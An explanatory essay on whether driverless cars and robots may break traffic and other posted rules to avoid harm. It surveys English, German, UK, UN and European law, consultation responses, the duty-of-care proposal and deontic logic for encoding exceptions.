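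*Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) uses section 34 to examine whether a driverless car may mount the pavement to avoid a collision. The paper notes that very few court decisions explain what subsection (4) covers. The section doesn't quite fit this example, because a pavement beside a carriageway is usually part of the road in law, and an older statute, the Highway Act 1835, forbids driving on it. The section applies more clearly to a car that leaves the road for a field or a riverside path.

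Parliament also exempted particular users from some rules. Under the *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984*, speed limits do not apply to a vehicle on fire brigade, ambulance or police business if keeping to the limit would hinder that work. Such exemptions can rule out the general defence of necessity. According to a summary of *Director of Public Prosecutions v Harris*, a 1994 case about a police driver, emergency drivers cannot plead necessity for crossing a junction against red lights, because a regulation already sets out the care they must take there. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code excludes the defence in similar cases. If a court decides that the legislature has already dealt with a driver's situation, an incomplete exception can therefore leave her worse off than no exception.

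In the timber case, British rules have at times been as clear as Hong Kong's. Commercial Motor's 1968 article *Double white lines* told lorry drivers that they could cross the lines to avoid an accident or because of circumstances outside their control.

Speeding is different because the offence contains no general exception for emergencies. Under the *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984*, a person who drives faster than the limit commits an offence, and the wording does not mention intention. Reed and colleagues describe this as strict liability, which means that prosecutors need to prove only the speed. A driver who accelerates for three seconds to escape a drifting lorry commits the same offence as one who is late for work, unless she can establish a defence.

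In practice, few people need that defence for three seconds of speeding, because the police rarely see it and can let the driver off with a warning. As Reed and colleagues point out, a driverless car can record every moment it spends above the limit. Prosecutors would then have to decide whether to charge every small excess, including those that prevented a crash, and the law on speeding has relied on such decisions being rare.

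### A choice made months earlier

Duress of circumstances excuses a person who acts out of fear, so it is hard to see how it could apply to a car, which feels none. English courts require the threat to be imminent and to be influencing the defendant at the time of the crime. The engineer who wrote the instruction to cross the line did so months before the timber fell and was in no danger. The maker could not rely on the passenger's fear either, because duress excuses only the person who acts under it, and prosecutors can still charge somebody who helped.

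Necessity as the lesser evil fits better, because it concerns the options and their consequences. Morawetz notes that people who help with a justified act share the justification, so an engineer might share it too. The text of section 3.02 does not require the danger to be imminent, although the Hawaii and New York versions do. Deciding in advance should not by itself count against anyone. If an instructor tells a learner driver to steer into an empty lane when something falls in front of her, she does not lose the defence by following that advice.

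The objection to programming the defence is that it turns an excuse for one act into a policy for a fleet. Morawetz distinguishes two ways of understanding necessity. As a rule of conduct, it permits people to break the law whenever that is the lesser evil, which is worrying because they may misjudge the harms or abuse the permission. As a rule for courts, it requires judges not to punish someone who reasonably tried to minimise harm. The second understanding largely removes these worries, since few people consult the law of necessity in an emergency. But a carmaker has time to consult it, and if it writes the defence into its software, every car running that software will apply the defence as a rule of conduct.

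Von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, contrasts human drivers with algorithms. A person approaching a yellow light can, in principle, decide freely whether to stop, and her habits and mood affect what she does, whereas an algorithm has a definite result for every situation. Von Ungern-Sternberg also insists that a self-driving car must respect every legal norm that applies to it, whatever the technical difficulties. Taken strictly, this would bar manufacturers from writing their own exceptions, so lawmakers would have to supply them.

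In 1915, the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop in time and will kill someone whether he goes straight on, left or right. Kohler asked whether a court could punish the driver for steering, and answered "certainly not". But a court can decline to punish a driver for a choice it would never recommend, so Kohler's answer about blame gives a legislator little help in deciding how every autonomous car should steer.

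Ivó Coca-Vila nevertheless argued in the journal *Criminal Law and Philosophy* in 2018 that criminal law's principles of justification should guide how cars behave when a collision is unavoidable. He rejected programming them simply to minimise total harm, because that ignores people's rights. His approach is more helpful than Kohler's because a principle of justification defines what a person may rightly do. Coca-Vila was writing about cases where somebody has to be hurt, and both he and the people he criticised could accept a swerve into an empty lane.

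A legislature could therefore approve such a swerve in advance without resolving the hard cases. It could also decide who is responsible for the swerve if the lane turns out to be occupied, a question that criminal defences leave to the court hearing the case.

### Germany: stop and ask a person

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in regular service. In its bill, the government presented this as a step beyond the trials already possible, beginning with defined areas of operation. A human technical supervisor takes over the driver's remaining duties. *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, a paper on the draft by the law firm Rödl & Partner, explains that the supervisor could deal with the vehicle from a control centre.

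Section 1e of the Act requires the vehicle to comply with the traffic rules by itself and to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must consider their importance and put human life first. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age.

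The section also covers a vehicle that could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law. The vehicle has to enter a minimal-risk condition, which the Act defines as stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes manoeuvres to the technical supervisor, along with the data needed to assess them, and the supervisor can approve one. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvres the supervisor specifies and refuse any that would endanger people.

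This works well for a car stuck behind an unloading truck with a continuous line beside it. The car stops and proposes to cross the line, and the supervisor looks at the data and decides. Because a person must approve the crossing and the machine must check that it is safe, a mistake by either one need not cause a crash. But the procedure depends on a working radio link. A Bundestag committee's proposed amendments to the bill require the vehicle to enter a minimal-risk condition if the link breaks. A car that loses contact behind the truck has to wait, even if the opposite lane is plainly empty.

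The procedure cannot help with the timber, because the car will hit it before anyone in a control centre can respond. Section 1e imposes two duties, to comply with the traffic rules and to have a system designed to avoid harm, but does not state which one prevails. The requirement to stop and ask concerns continuing a journey, which would be a strange description of a swerve that prevents an injury. German law also has a general necessity provision for minor offences, section 16 of the Act on Regulatory Offences. Under it, a person may lawfully break a rule to avert a present danger if there is no other way to avert it and the interest protected substantially outweighs the one harmed. The most sensible reading is that the car may swerve where this provision would cover a human driver. But the car's software would then have half a second to apply a test that judges normally apply afterwards.

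### The United Kingdom: a low risk of breaking the law

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission published their final report on automated vehicles in January 2022. Earlier in the review, they had asked the public whether a driverless car should ever mount the pavement or exceed the speed limit, and the replies conflicted. Their final recommendations focused on who should be responsible for a breach. They recommended that the person in the driving seat be immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. The company that put the vehicle forward for authorisation should answer to a regulator, with powers ranging from warnings and fines to withdrawing the authorisation.

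A regulator is better suited than a criminal court to dealing with rules broken for safety. It can ask why a car crossed a line, examine how the rest of the fleet behaves in similar situations, and order a software change, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether somebody was guilty on one occasion. But relying on a regulator does not tell engineers beforehand which departures from the rules will be accepted.

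Parliament adopted much of the scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely" and "legally" without anyone controlling or monitoring it. It travels safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. An infraction is, roughly, something that would be an offence or incur a penalty if a person were driving.

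The definition of "legally" is unusual because it makes lawful driving a matter of probability. A model that crosses a double line once in a hundred million miles, each time to avoid an obstacle, could easily pass the test, while one that habitually drives slightly above the speed limit might fail even if each breach were harmless. Passing the test does not make any particular breach lawful, and the regulator can still act on that breach. It is also unclear how duress of circumstances would apply when the regulator assesses whether an infraction took place, because the human driver used for comparison would have had good cause to fear for her life but is hypothetical.

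Much depends on the Statement of Safety Principles, which the Act requires the government to prepare after consulting businesses and road users. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The government called for evidence on them in June 2025 and planned to have the Act fully working in the second half of 2027. If the statement referred only to careful and competent drivers, it would be unclear whether a car may cross a double line to avoid hitting timber, because such drivers keep to their side of the line and also avoid timber. The statement could resolve this by specifying which rules a car may break to avoid a collision.

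### European advice and a United Nations regulation

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission made twenty recommendations, the fourth of which addressed breaking traffic rules. The group treated these rules as a means to road safety. It said policymakers should consider when to change a rule, when a vehicle might depart from one, and when the vehicle should hand control to a human who can decide whether to break the rule. Reed and colleagues wrote their paper partly to work out how a car could follow this recommendation.

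The three options suit different situations. Handing over control can work for the unloading truck, and German law provides something close to it. It does not work when timber lands in front of the car, because people need several seconds to take over safely. Changing the rule would deal with the timber, but only the second option, which lets the vehicle depart from the rule on its own, helps when lawmakers have not foreseen the danger and nobody has time to intervene. However, the recommendation is only advice and does not authorize any vehicle to break a rule.

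United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has been in force since January 2021 and is binding in the countries that apply it. It covers systems that drive a car on motorways and similar roads while a human driver stays ready to take over. The system must follow the traffic rules of the country it is in, and it must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. The original version let the car steer round an imminent danger but not cross a lane marking in the process, so the car could only brake if timber blocked its whole lane.

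That restriction was easier to defend when the regulation only allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour. A car braking hard from that speed on a dry road stops in about 20 metres. Since 2023 the regulation has allowed speeds of up to 130 kilometres per hour, from which stopping takes more than four times the distance, so staying in lane can lead to much more harm. The same UN forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a regulation covering automated driving systems in general.

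Road legislation of this kind does not apply to the patrol robot indoors. Opening a door marked "Keep closed" usually breaks the owner's instruction but not the criminal law, so the owner could authorise the robot to open it in an emergency. If fire-safety law requires the door to stay shut, a human guard could plead necessity, but the robot's operator would face the same difficulties as a carmaker.

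The regimes differ in who may authorise a departure from a rule, and in when that person has to decide.

| Regime | Who may authorise a departure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, section 3.02 | Nobody beforehand; a judge or jury may find it justified | After the act |
| English duress of circumstances | Nobody beforehand; magistrates or a jury may excuse it | After the act |
| Road Traffic Act 1988, section 34(4) | Parliament, for emergencies that the driver can prove | Before the act |
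| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e | The technical supervisor, if the manoeuvre endangers nobody | While the vehicle is stopped |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Nobody case by case; the government accepts a low overall risk of infractions | When it authorises the vehicle |
| European expert group, recommendation 4 | Undecided between lawmakers, the vehicle and a human who takes control | Depends on the option |
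| UN Regulation No. 157 | Only the lawmakers of each country, through exceptions in their traffic rules | Before the act |

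## Should a machine ever break a posted rule on its own judgment?

A court may excuse a driver who crossed a double line to avoid the timber, but a carmaker has to decide beforehand whether its cars should cross. The case for letting them do so has four premises:

1. The posted rule exists to prevent harm.
2. In some situations, obeying it raises the expected harm (the severity of each possible injury, multiplied by its probability and added up).
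3. A machine can recognise some of those situations in time to act.
4. Nothing else at stake in them outweighs the harm that breaking the rule would avert.

If these are all true, the machine should break the rule in the situations it recognises. One good example is enough to show that much, and timber in front of a car that has an empty lane beside it looks like one. A person can therefore accept the argument and still think overrides should be extremely rare.

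In his 1956 article *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule worship" for obeying a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) quotes a Californian judge who thought, in a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". But Smart accepted that people should follow rules as rough guides when they have no time to work out the consequences, or might be biased about them. An opponent of overrides can answer him by showing that one of the premises for overriding a rule is false, or that machines will apply it wrongly too often.

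### What the Law Commissions' consultation found

Many of the objections come from the consultation in which the Law Commissions asked about mounting the pavement and exceeding the speed limit. It opened in November 2018 and drew 178 responses, including some from carmakers, police forces, charities, law firms and private individuals.

The Scottish Law Commission's full analysis of the responses shows that 124 respondents addressed the question about the pavement. Of these, 70 (56%) expressly supported mounting it to let an emergency vehicle pass, 64 (52%) to avoid a collision, and 46 (37%) to keep traffic moving. It is odd that avoiding a collision came second, since that purpose is the most directly about preventing injury. The difference is probably due to speed. A car can make way for an ambulance at walking pace, but one that swerves to avoid a collision may hit the kerb fast enough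 to burst a tyre. Brake, a road safety charity, opposed all sudden manoeuvres onto pavements but accepted slow ones for emergency vehicles.

Supporters mostly argued that an automated car should have the same options as a human driver. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, said the public already accepts that some rules outrank others, so a driver may use an empty pavement to avoid a child who has jumped into the road. Opponents pointed out that people on the pavement are unprotected, and that deaf, blind or elderly pedestrians may not get out of the way. Hitting a lamp post could also injure the passengers. Transport Systems Catapult, a British technology centre, expected that swerving would extremely rarely be the best option where the speed limit is 30 miles per hour.

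Reed and colleagues examined the assumptions behind the proposals for mounting the kerb. These include that mounting is less risky than staying on the road, that the car can detect kerbs and pedestrians reliably, and that it mounts at about the speed of a parking manoeuvre. They doubt that these assumptions always hold. The speed assumption is especially problematic, because a car moving that slowly can usually avoid a collision by stopping.

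Opinion was almost evenly split among 123 respondents on whether automated cars should be allowed to speed within the tolerances that the police already apply, which are 10% plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Nobody wanted automated cars to go markedly faster than the limit on ordinary roads. Supporters said speeding could let a car finish overtaking before it meets oncoming traffic, or slow gradually when the limit drops. Some also wanted automated cars to match the speed of the traffic around them, because large differences in speed can contribute to crashes.

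The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 motorists for the consultation. Of these, 85% would let an automated car exceed the limit within those tolerances for safety, and 68% would let it do so to maintain traffic flow. In a much smaller poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 80% (28 respondents) said that automated vehicles should never mount the pavement. The polls asked different questions, but motorists benefit more from a flexible speed limit, and disabled pedestrians are at greater risk from a car on the pavement. Since respondents to a consultation choose to take part, the percentages are weak evidence of what the public thinks, and the reasons people gave are more useful.

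### Premise 1: the rule exists to prevent harm

Posted rules often serve purposes besides preventing injury. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a British road safety charity, told the Law Commissions that speed limits also serve traffic flow and the environment. A machine that considers only injuries will miss these purposes. But three seconds of extra speed adds very little noise or pollution, so the other purposes of a speed limit hardly matter in an emergency. The patrol robot's case is harder because the sign on the door doesn't state a purpose, so its designers would have to ask the building's owner.

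There may also be a duty to obey the law that does not depend on what each law is for. The philosopher W. D. Ross offered a way to think about such duties. He held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others. He called each a prima facie duty, meaning that it determines what to do unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls this the most innovative element of his theory. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross says that a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose may break the promise to prevent a serious accident or help its victims.

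He traced the duty to obey the law to three sources: gratitude for what the state provides, an implicit promise people make by continuing to live there, and the good that laws do. Gratitude and promises make little sense for a car, but they could apply to its maker, which uses public roads to earn money and may have assured a regulator that its cars will obey the law. Even so, the duty remains prima facie, and preventing a serious injury seems to outweigh it in the timber case. The argument for overrides therefore requires only that the other reasons for obeying be less important in the case at hand, not that rules exist only to prevent harm.

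Ross also thought that breaking an outweighed duty creates new obligations. The man who misses the meeting owes his friend an explanation and perhaps some way of making up for it. Something similar seems right for machines, so when a car has crossed the line, its maker should report it.

### Premise 2: obeying the rule sometimes raises expected harm

Some respondents denied that speeding ever makes anyone safer. They argued that a car that has to speed to get out of danger should not have got into that position, or should abandon the manoeuvre. Professor Phil Goodwin called the safety benefit of speeding while overtaking a "folk myth". Professor John Parkin argued that a faster car has less time to detect a hazard and hits it with more energy. At 35 miles per hour a car carries 36% more energy than at 30.

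Amey, an engineering company, offered a counterexample. A car overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway detects a broken-down lorry ahead in the outside lane, and it may have to exceed the speed limit to pass the first lorry before reaching the second. The objectors could fairly reply that the car should brake and drop back behind the first lorry. That would usually be right, but it would not help if another vehicle were following too closely, or if a lorry drifted into the car's lane without warning. Careful driving makes such emergencies rarer but does not eliminate them.

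Even if the car did make an earlier mistake, the objection fails, because blame for that mistake is separate from what the car should do next. D'Amato and colleagues point out that a car which created the danger may lose the defence of necessity but should still avoid injuring people. If it misjudged an overtake and can now avoid a head-on crash only by exceeding the speed limit, obeying the limit will not undo the mistake. When a car does speed for this reason, the maker should examine the preceding ten seconds. If the fleet's cars often have to speed to avoid crashes, they are probably overtaking when they shouldn't.

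Predictability is a more serious difficulty, because other people act on what they expect the car to do. Reed and colleagues suggest that if people expect automated cars always to stop at red lights, a car that goes through one may be driving without reasonable consideration for them. They cite the engineer Noah Goodall, who found that automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall thought the way the vehicles decided where and when to stop at intersections probably contributed.

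This figure shows that surprising other drivers is dangerous, but not that breaking rules is what surprises them. Drivers can also run into a car that stops lawfully where they would have kept going. Whether an override surprises people depends on what they can see. The driver behind the car can probably see the timber and will expect the car to brake or swerve, and no oncoming driver is relying on the double line. By contrast, suppose the car runs a red light because a van behind it has failed to brake. A driver on the crossing road sees only a green light and then a car in front of her. The car should include her likely reaction when it calculates expected harm, and that reaction will often make waiting at the light safer.

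### Premise 3: the machine can recognise some of these situations

The Parliamentary Advisory Council doubted that an automated car could compare the dangers on the road and the pavement quickly or accurately enough. Reed and colleagues add that no set of training examples can cover every emergency, and that a car trained on examples does not learn why mounting the pavement was right in one case and wrong in another.

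For the premise to hold in the timber case, the car needs to measure the obstacle, its own speed, the distance between them and the space in the next lane. It doesn't need to recognise every emergency or have a general concept of one. D'Amato and colleagues use such measurements to define an imminent collision. They draw an imaginary boundary around the car, at or just beyond its bodywork to allow for sensor error, and treat a collision as imminent when the software predicts that something will cross it. If a bend hides the opposite lane, the car cannot detect whether it is clear, and D'Amato and colleagues warn that swerving into a hidden area could count as negligence.

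How often machines will raise false alarms is a separate question. It depends on the sensors and on how much evidence the designers require before the car acts. The patrol robot has the harder task because its only evidence is a voice.

### Premise 4: nothing else outweighs the harm averted

An override that saves someone can still be a bad idea if permitting it makes roads more dangerous overall. Transport Systems Catapult predicted that if regulators allow any tolerance above the speed limit, that tolerance will "effectively become the new limit", because manufacturers will compete to make their cars attractive. A car that can always do 35 in a 30 zone gets its passengers home sooner. The harm from thousands of slightly faster journeys could easily exceed the benefit in a few emergencies.

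This is a good argument against a tolerance, which a car could use at any time. An override for an imminent collision lasts a few seconds and does not shorten the journey, so manufacturers have little to compete over. Some respondents wanted to limit any speeding to 5 or 10 seconds. A manufacturer could, however, gradually loosen its definition of "imminent". A regulator could check for this by counting overrides, since overrides on every trip would show that the car was speeding without real emergencies.

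Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer and one of D'Amato's co-authors, makes a similar distinction in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). He rejects the idea that automated cars should speed because people do, and holds that they may break a traffic law only when necessary to avoid a collision.

Scale matters too, because a maker's choice governs its whole fleet, much as a law applies to everyone. *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Lawlor, 2021) shows how such a policy can give people power over one another. In one case, a woman runs across a road, correctly judging that she can clear an approaching car's lane in time. Five friends run after her and end up in the car's path. If cars swerve to minimise deaths, this one will avoid the five and hit her, so her friends will have caused her death by following her.

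Lawlor's example counts against policies that move danger from one person to another, but not against crossing into an empty lane. Banning overrides doesn't avoid the problem of scale either, because a ban is also a policy for the whole fleet, and every car under it will hit the timber. But a software mistake can do more harm than the same mistake by one driver, because if the software takes a drifting plastic bag for a solid obstacle, thousands of cars may swerve.

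Scale also affects whether Smart's charge of rule worship applies. If an engineer bans overrides because false alarms would injure more people than the overrides would save, she has compared two policies and chosen the safer one, so the charge doesn't apply to her. It would apply if testing later showed that a narrow exception would prevent more injuries than it caused, and she refused to add it simply because it broke the rule.

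The remaining objection is that an unelected carmaker seems to take over the legislature's job when it decides which traffic laws its cars will obey. The Metropolitan Police told the Law Commissions that a vehicle should always obey the law, and that any deviation was a matter for the person in charge of it. Reed and colleagues think that elected legislators should define which risks are acceptable, and report that developers want clear guidance. Schauer's point that a rule determines who decides, as well as what to do, supports the same conclusion.

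D'Amato and colleagues offer a partial answer. Where the law recognises necessity, a maker that programs a car to cross an empty lane is applying a public standard, not its own. They say that a developer that merely thinks a rule is inconvenient and does nothing for safety should raise the matter with regulators and obey the rule in the meantime.

This answer works only for cases that the law and most people would judge the same way. Almost nobody would want the car to hit the timber rather than cross a painted line. But suppose the car could protect its passengers by driving onto a pavement, with a small chance of hitting someone there. The consultation shows that people disagree about using the pavement at all, and a maker has no special authority to decide for them.

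### The duty-of-care view

D'Amato and colleagues, who include engineers at Ford, propose a general policy for such cases. It starts from the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. Under the policy, an automated car owes this duty to each road user separately and may not breach its duty to one person to help another. The car may break a traffic rule only if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying the rule would lead to greater harm, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else.

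To turn this into software, they give the car a minimum distance to keep from other road users, which varies with factors such as speed and the road surface. They call the person or object that the car is about to hit the imminent hazard. The car then looks for a path in the following order:

1. It tries to avoid the collision while obeying the traffic code and keeping its distance from everyone.
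2. If it can't, it may come too close to the imminent hazard, but it still obeys the code.
3. If a collision remains unavoidable, it may break the code, provided that it keeps its distance from everyone else and can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state by the end of the manoeuvre.
4. If no such path exists, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to reduce the impact, still without endangering anyone else.

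In their example, a pedestrian steps in front of the car on a road with a double yellow line. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If another car is coming, it stays in its lane and brakes, even though it will hit the pedestrian. If someone comes too close but the software predicts no collision, the car has to obey the traffic code.

The policy holds up well against most of the earlier objections. It gives manufacturers no general tolerance to exploit, and nobody can use it to push danger onto a bystander, as Lawlor's five runners do. The car also does not have to estimate how badly each person would be hurt, which Gerdes considers practically impossible in the time available. He adds that drivers who follow the rules should be able to expect automated cars not to hit them to save somebody else.

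Gerdes describes the policy as resolving the conflict with the person who created it, but this explanation does not fit every case. In another of Lawlor's cases, a freak wind blows two pedestrians off the pavement and into the path of a car. They have done nothing wrong, yet under the duty-of-care view the car must brake and hit them if every way round would endanger someone else. The principle seems to be that the car should not bring new people into a collision, whoever is to blame.

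Lawlor defends a similar principle without relying on blame. He treats pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands as safe spaces, which a car may not enter if doing so puts anyone there at more than negligible risk. He extends the idea to anyone who is somewhere they are allowed to be, including passengers in a lawfully driven car. Because the test depends on where people are, the software does not have to determine whether somebody jumped, slipped or was too young to know better.

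Neither account gives the patrol robot much guidance. It is not about to collide with anyone, so under a policy that permits rule-breaking only to avoid collisions, it would leave the door closed.

### When a small harm would prevent a large one

The duty-of-care view is least convincing when the harm to the bystander is slight. Suppose a four-year-old runs into the road, and the car will hit her at 25 miles per hour if it brakes in its lane. Almost any driver would cross the double line to miss her, even though the car would then scrape an empty van parked on the far side.

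Under D'Amato and colleagues' principles, the car would apparently hit the child. They interpret harm as a collision of any severity, and say that a car facing one collision must not intentionally create another. They also apply the minimum distance to objects as well as people. This is probably an oversight, since they want their principles to put care for humans first, and it is easy to fix. An empty van has no rights, and insurers can handle its owner's claim for a new door. The policy should allow the car to damage property when that is the only way to avoid seriously injuring someone.

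If the van had a driver, she would get a jolt and perhaps a bruised elbow. She has done nothing wrong, and swerving would shift harm onto her. The official answer is still to hit the child, and this time that result is deliberate. Lawlor's position is less clear, because he allows a swerve that imposes a negligible risk but does not say what counts as negligible, except that a 1% chance of death is far too high.

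Lawlor reaches that figure with a case in which a truck appears in front of a car carrying five passengers. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 90% chance of a collision, in which each passenger would have a 40% chance of dying. Each passenger's overall risk of death is therefore 36%, which gives 1.8 expected deaths. If the car swerves, it has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian on the pavement, who would then have a 10% chance of dying, which gives 0.01 expected deaths. Lawlor says the car should not swerve, although staying in lane carries 180 times the expected deaths. He compares swerving to a surgeon performing a procedure on a healthy patient without consent, with a 1% chance of killing him, in order to save five others.

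The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a surgeon who refuses to operate lets five people die of diseases he did not cause, whereas a car that stays in its lane runs over the child itself. Ross thought the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them, and that distinction explains much of what would be wrong with operating. But the car would directly injure either the child or the van driver, so the same duty applies to both, and a bruised elbow should not count for as much as a child's life.

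The best argument for the strict policy is that the software may be wrong about the elbow. The van driver could be leaning out of her window, or a cyclist could be hidden behind the van. Gerdes is right that a car cannot make fine comparisons between injuries in a fraction of a second, but the difference between a scrape at 5 miles per hour and hitting a child at 25 is large. Engineers could define in advance a narrow exception that allows light contact with an enclosed vehicle when the car would otherwise hit an unprotected person at a dangerous speed. It would not allow contact with pedestrians or cyclists, for whom even a light knock can be serious. Because the exception would shift some harm onto blameless people, a legislature or regulator should approve it before any maker uses it.

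Passengers are the easiest people to ask to accept a risk. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, considers whether an automated vehicle should expose its own passengers to a small risk to protect others from an equal or greater one. Hard braking already does this, and few passengers would object to a sore neck if it saved the child. They could reasonably object to a car that drove off a cliff to save five pedestrians who had run into the road, a choice that Lawlor describes and rejects. A maker can tell its customers before they get in how much risk the car will expose them to, but it can't tell the woman in the van.

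## Can the exceptions be written into the rules?

If a regulator approves a narrow exception, such as letting a car cross a double line into an empty lane to avoid a crash, engineers still have to build it into the car's software. One way is to store the traffic code as a list of explicit statements and attach each exception to the rule it limits. The software then works out what the traffic code allows in a given situation and can record every step.

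### Rules that can lose

Logicians write such statements in deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions. Its three basic operators are O for obligatory, F for forbidden and P for permitted. O(stop) means the car must stop, F(cross) means it must not cross the line, and P(cross) means it may. Forbidding an act is the same as requiring the agent not to do it, and an agent may do whatever no norm forbids. F(cross) and P(cross) therefore cannot both be true.

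Ordinary logic handles exceptions badly because new information never removes a conclusion. If nobody may cross a solid line, this car may not cross it, even after we add a fact about timber. People reason more flexibly. In Joyce's example, someone sees a light in the night sky and takes it for a star, then for a meteor when it moves, and then for an aeroplane when it flashes. Defeasible logic allows this kind of revision. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, supports its conclusion unless a stronger or more specific consideration defeats it.

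The ban on crossing and an exception for the timber could look like this:

- R1: solid line ⇒ F(cross)
- R2: solid line, collision ahead, no lawful way to avoid it, opposite lane clear ⇒ P(cross)
- R2 outranks R1.

When the timber lands, the software derives the permission in four steps:

1. There is a solid line, so R1 supports F(cross).
2. All the conditions of R2 hold, so R2 supports P(cross).
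3. The two conclusions contradict each other, so at most one can stand.
4. R2 outranks R1, so F(cross) falls and P(cross) stands.

If a motorcyclist is in the opposite lane, R2 does not apply and the ban still applies. If nobody had ranked the two rules, a cautious defeasible logic would draw neither conclusion, so the car could not determine whether it may cross the line.

P(cross) only permits crossing. A car that stayed in its lane and hit the timber would comply with both rules, so the designers also need R3: collision ahead ⇒ O(avoid). Crossing is the only way to avoid the timber, and R2 has removed the ban, so the car should cross. When the car has room to brake, R2 does not apply, and braking satisfies both R1 and R3.

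R3 causes trouble when the car cannot avoid a collision. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) deals with a similar duty, not to hit anyone from behind, which comes from a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If a collision has become unavoidable through no fault of the car, no controller can meet that duty. The paper therefore rewrites it as a duty not to deliberately ensure a collision. In its logic, an agent deliberately ensures an outcome only if some other outcome was still possible, so the duty lapses automatically when a collision is certain. The designers don't have to list an exception, but the change also removes a reason to brake, so they would need a separate duty to make the impact as light as possible.

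Where the traffic code does not include R2's exception, as in British Columbia, a car that follows R2 is still overriding the ban, even if R2 is written into its software.

### When the tie-breakers disagree

In this example the designers ranked R2 above R1 by hand. For a whole traffic code they would want a general method, and lawyers have three traditional ones. Under *lex specialis* the more specific norm prevails, under *lex posterior* the later one, and under *lex superior* the one from the higher authority. R2 prevails over R1 under *lex specialis* because it applies only where R1 does and adds further conditions.

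The tie-breakers can give opposite answers. Suppose a 2010 law let drivers cross a solid line to avoid an obstruction. In 2025, after several head-on crashes, the legislature passed a general ban on crossing solid lines that did not mention obstructions. The driver who swerves round the timber is within the law if the more specific rule prevails, but not if the later one does. Under a further legal maxim, a later general law does not repeal an earlier specific one. This presumption is sensible because legislators who pass a broad ban have often forgotten the old exception, but it does not apply if they clearly meant to abolish that exception. A car's software cannot take their intention into account unless somebody encodes it.

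A specific rule can also conflict with one of higher authority, as when a detailed Dutch traffic regulation requires something dangerous and Article 5 of the higher-ranking Act forbids it. The Act has to prevail, because otherwise any detailed regulation would override the general duty meant to correct it. Legislators can avoid such disputes by stating which rule takes priority, as British Columbia's section on double lines does.

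### Two methods for resolving conflicts

The 2024 calculus by Olson and colleagues resolves conflicts only by date. It separates what a person has stated from what follows from it. An obligation carries over to more general acts, so someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection. A prohibition carries over to more specific acts, so someone who must not cook must not cook peppers. A later contrary statement blocks these inferences where the two statements overlap.

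On the road, a ban on crossing the line implies a ban on crossing it to overtake and a ban on crossing it to avoid a collision. If the legislature later makes it optional to cross to avoid a collision, the second ban no longer follows, but the first still does. The later permission makes an exception to the ban, as R2 does, without anyone having to rank the two norms by hand.

Olson and colleagues call the preference for specific norms a red herring. They argue that when the narrower norm prevails regardless of order, the two norms never truly conflicted, as with the detour sign and the ban on left turns. Under the calculus, the later norm prevails when two do conflict, so the general ban of 2025 cancels the exception of 2010, contrary to the lawyers' maxim.

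Dates work well for tracking one person's changing wishes, but the sections of a traffic code often have the same date. If the ban and the exception took effect together, each would block the other under the calculus's axioms, and the car would get no answer. The philosopher John Horty's approach is a better model of a statute. As Olson and colleagues point out, his work was closer to legal theory, and he treated norms as a set with no order in time.

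Joyce's method lets the designer choose the tie-breaker. It draws on argumentation theory, which represents arguments as points and attacks between them as links. Joyce treats each norm as an argument and links any two that conflict. The program then gives linked points different colours, so norms of the same colour never conflict. It scores each colour by counting how often its norms outrank the norms they conflict with under the chosen tie-breaker. It keeps the highest-scoring set of norms and adds any leftover norm that conflicts with nothing in it.

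The most useful addition is curtailment, which Joyce takes from earlier work on systems of software agents. It keeps an overridden norm in force wherever the two norms do not conflict. If an agent must work from nine to five and must take a lunch break from twelve to one, the program changes the required working hours to nine to twelve and one to five. In the same way, it could turn the ban on crossing a solid line into a ban on crossing except to avoid a collision.

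Because the program scores norms in groups, it can drop a safety norm in favour of a lower-ranked one. Suppose a car has five norms. "Avoid injuring people" conflicts with "do not cross the line" and outranks it. "Stop at red lights" conflicts with "keep up with the traffic" and "arrive on time", and outranks both. The program could give one colour to the red-light and line norms, and another to the remaining three. The first group outranks the second in two conflicts and is outranked in one, so the program keeps the ban on crossing the line and drops the duty to avoid injury. With curtailment, the duty would apply only where the car could meet it without crossing the line, even though the duty should take priority. A different colouring gives the right result, but which colouring the program finds can depend on how it breaks a tie.

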